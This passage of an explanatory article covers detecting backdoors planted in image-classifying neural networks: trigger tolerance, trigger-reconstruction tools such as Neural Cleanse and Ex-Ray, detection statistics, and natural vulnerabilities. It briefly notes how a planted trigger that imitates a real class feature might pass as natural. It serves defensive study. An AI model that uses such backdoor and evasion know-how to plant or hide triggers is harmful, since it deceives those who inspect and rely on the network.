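Abad's group found that a backdoor responds to many patterns, while Tyukin's group found that a test may reveal none of them. Their assumptions differ in several ways:

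| | Abad and colleagues | Tyukin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the response | Training on poisoned pictures | A direct edit to a finished network |
| Inputs that must work | Most pictures with the trigger, even after small changes | One chosen input, exactly as computed |
| Search for other activations | By someone with full access to the network and the original trigger | By an owner who runs a fixed set of pictures |

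The most important difference is that Tyukin and colleagues did not require their trigger to survive any change. They treated pixel values as exact real numbers and did not examine the effect of rounding, so saving the trigger as an ordinary image file might stop it from working. A printed sticker has to work across a much larger range of inputs. The argument for alternative triggers assumes that kind of tolerance, so it doesn't apply to a response that has to work for only one exact input.

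Whether someone finds a region that sets off the trigger also depends on their access to the network. A region can contain a huge number of patterns but no ordinary photographs, so someone who can search inside the network may find it easily even if an owner with a fixed test set never does. The results would conflict only if every backdoor had to respond to inputs that are common in practice, and neither group shows this.

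For an owner with a trusted copy of the network, Tyukin and colleagues suggest the simpler option of comparing hash codes, which would reveal an edit no matter how narrow the response is. This doesn't help a buyer whose only copy already contains the backdoor.

### How inspectors use the tolerance

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct one from the network. Neural Cleanse, an early tool (2019), searches for a small pattern for each class that makes the network give clean pictures that class's label, then compares the sizes of the patterns. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it may be the target of a backdoor. The reconstruction can differ from the real trigger, since any pattern inside the region activates the backdoor.

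Lin and colleagues tested the tool on networks that had learned the square patch at different opacities:

| Opacity in training | Success of the planted trigger | Success of the reconstruction | Size of the reconstruction | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.75% | 100% | 593 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 67.66% | 100% | 405 | 25.1 |
| 0.6 | 98.33% | 100% | 212 | 50.1 |
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 100% | 341 | 29.8 |

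At an opacity of 0.2, the planted trigger did no better than guessing, but the reconstructed pattern worked every time. The tool more likely found an ordinary weakness, although Lin and colleagues take the result as a sign that faint triggers are easier to detect. If the pattern's size is its total coverage over the picture's 1,024 pixels, it replaced more than half of the picture. The low anomaly index also suggests that no class stood out much from the others. A perfect success rate is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless the pattern is also unusually small.

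The index was lower at full opacity than at 0.6, which would fit a narrower response, but the values varied a lot between runs. The full-opacity index was still far higher than for the backdoors that had failed. FeatureRE, a later tool, classified the full-opacity network as clean.

In the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe, the best reconstruction methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 across five rounds at separating clean image classifiers from backdoored ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction works less well when the trigger isn't small and consistent, or when several triggers lead to the same label.

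One of the programme's teams worked out why tolerance makes a backdoor easier to detect. They measured the distance, $d$, between the behaviour of a clean network and that of a backdoored one. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary pictures on which the trigger would work if someone added it, and let $\beta$ be how heavily the backdoored network weights pictures with the trigger, relative to the same pictures without it. If pictures with the trigger practically never occur by chance, the team's upper and lower limits for the distance meet at

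$$d \approx \frac{\beta q}{1 + \beta q}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the distance is about 0.01 for a trigger that works on one class in ten and about 0.09 for one that works on every picture. The team calls pictures on which even a slightly altered trigger works "robust inputs". A more tolerant trigger has more robust inputs, which increases $q$ and therefore the distance. Side-effect inputs, the trigger-free pictures on which the two networks disagree, increase the distance further.

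### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Shortcuts that a clean network learns on its own can also look like planted triggers. In an example from Reese and colleagues, schools in aerial photographs often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so a network may label a base with a pitch as a school. The programme's testers came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the response.

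Such cases make false activations harder to define. If a backdoor's target class is "school", a base with a pitch that the classifier mislabels as a school counts as a false activation, even if the backdoor didn't cause the mistake.

Clean networks that look suspicious are fairly common. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, which also covered text models, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. In some rounds, these networks had received more training against adversarial examples than the other clean ones, which may be why they looked suspicious.

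Ex-Ray, a tool from the same programme, is designed to separate natural responses from planted ones. If Alex and Brian differ mainly in their noses, putting Brian's nose on a picture of Alex will make a face recognition network classify the picture as Brian. Ex-Ray compares the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely agree, it classifies the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of several detection tools by 2% to 41%. But a planted trigger that imitates a real feature of the target class could presumably be classified as natural too.

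The testers also looked for natural vulnerabilities in a network that classifies satellite pictures. They compared its error rate on one class, $y$, under two conditions:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{error} \mid Z = z,\ Y = y) - P(\text{error} \mid Z = z',\ Y = y)$$

$Y$ is the true class and $Z$ is a condition that should not affect the label, such as the time of day. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. The testers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The time of day may not be the cause, however, because satellites may photograph different places at different hours.

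When a picture without the planted trigger receives the target label, the result from a comparable clean network helps to narrow down the cause:

| | The clean network also gives the target label | Only the suspect network does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the picture resembles the trigger | Ordinary error or natural vulnerability | Side-effect input |
| Something in the picture resembles the trigger | The object confuses both networks | Probable response to a look-alike |

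One picture is not enough for a firm conclusion, because two clean networks with different starting weights also disagree on some pictures. Running the test pictures through several clean networks shows how much disagreement is normal.
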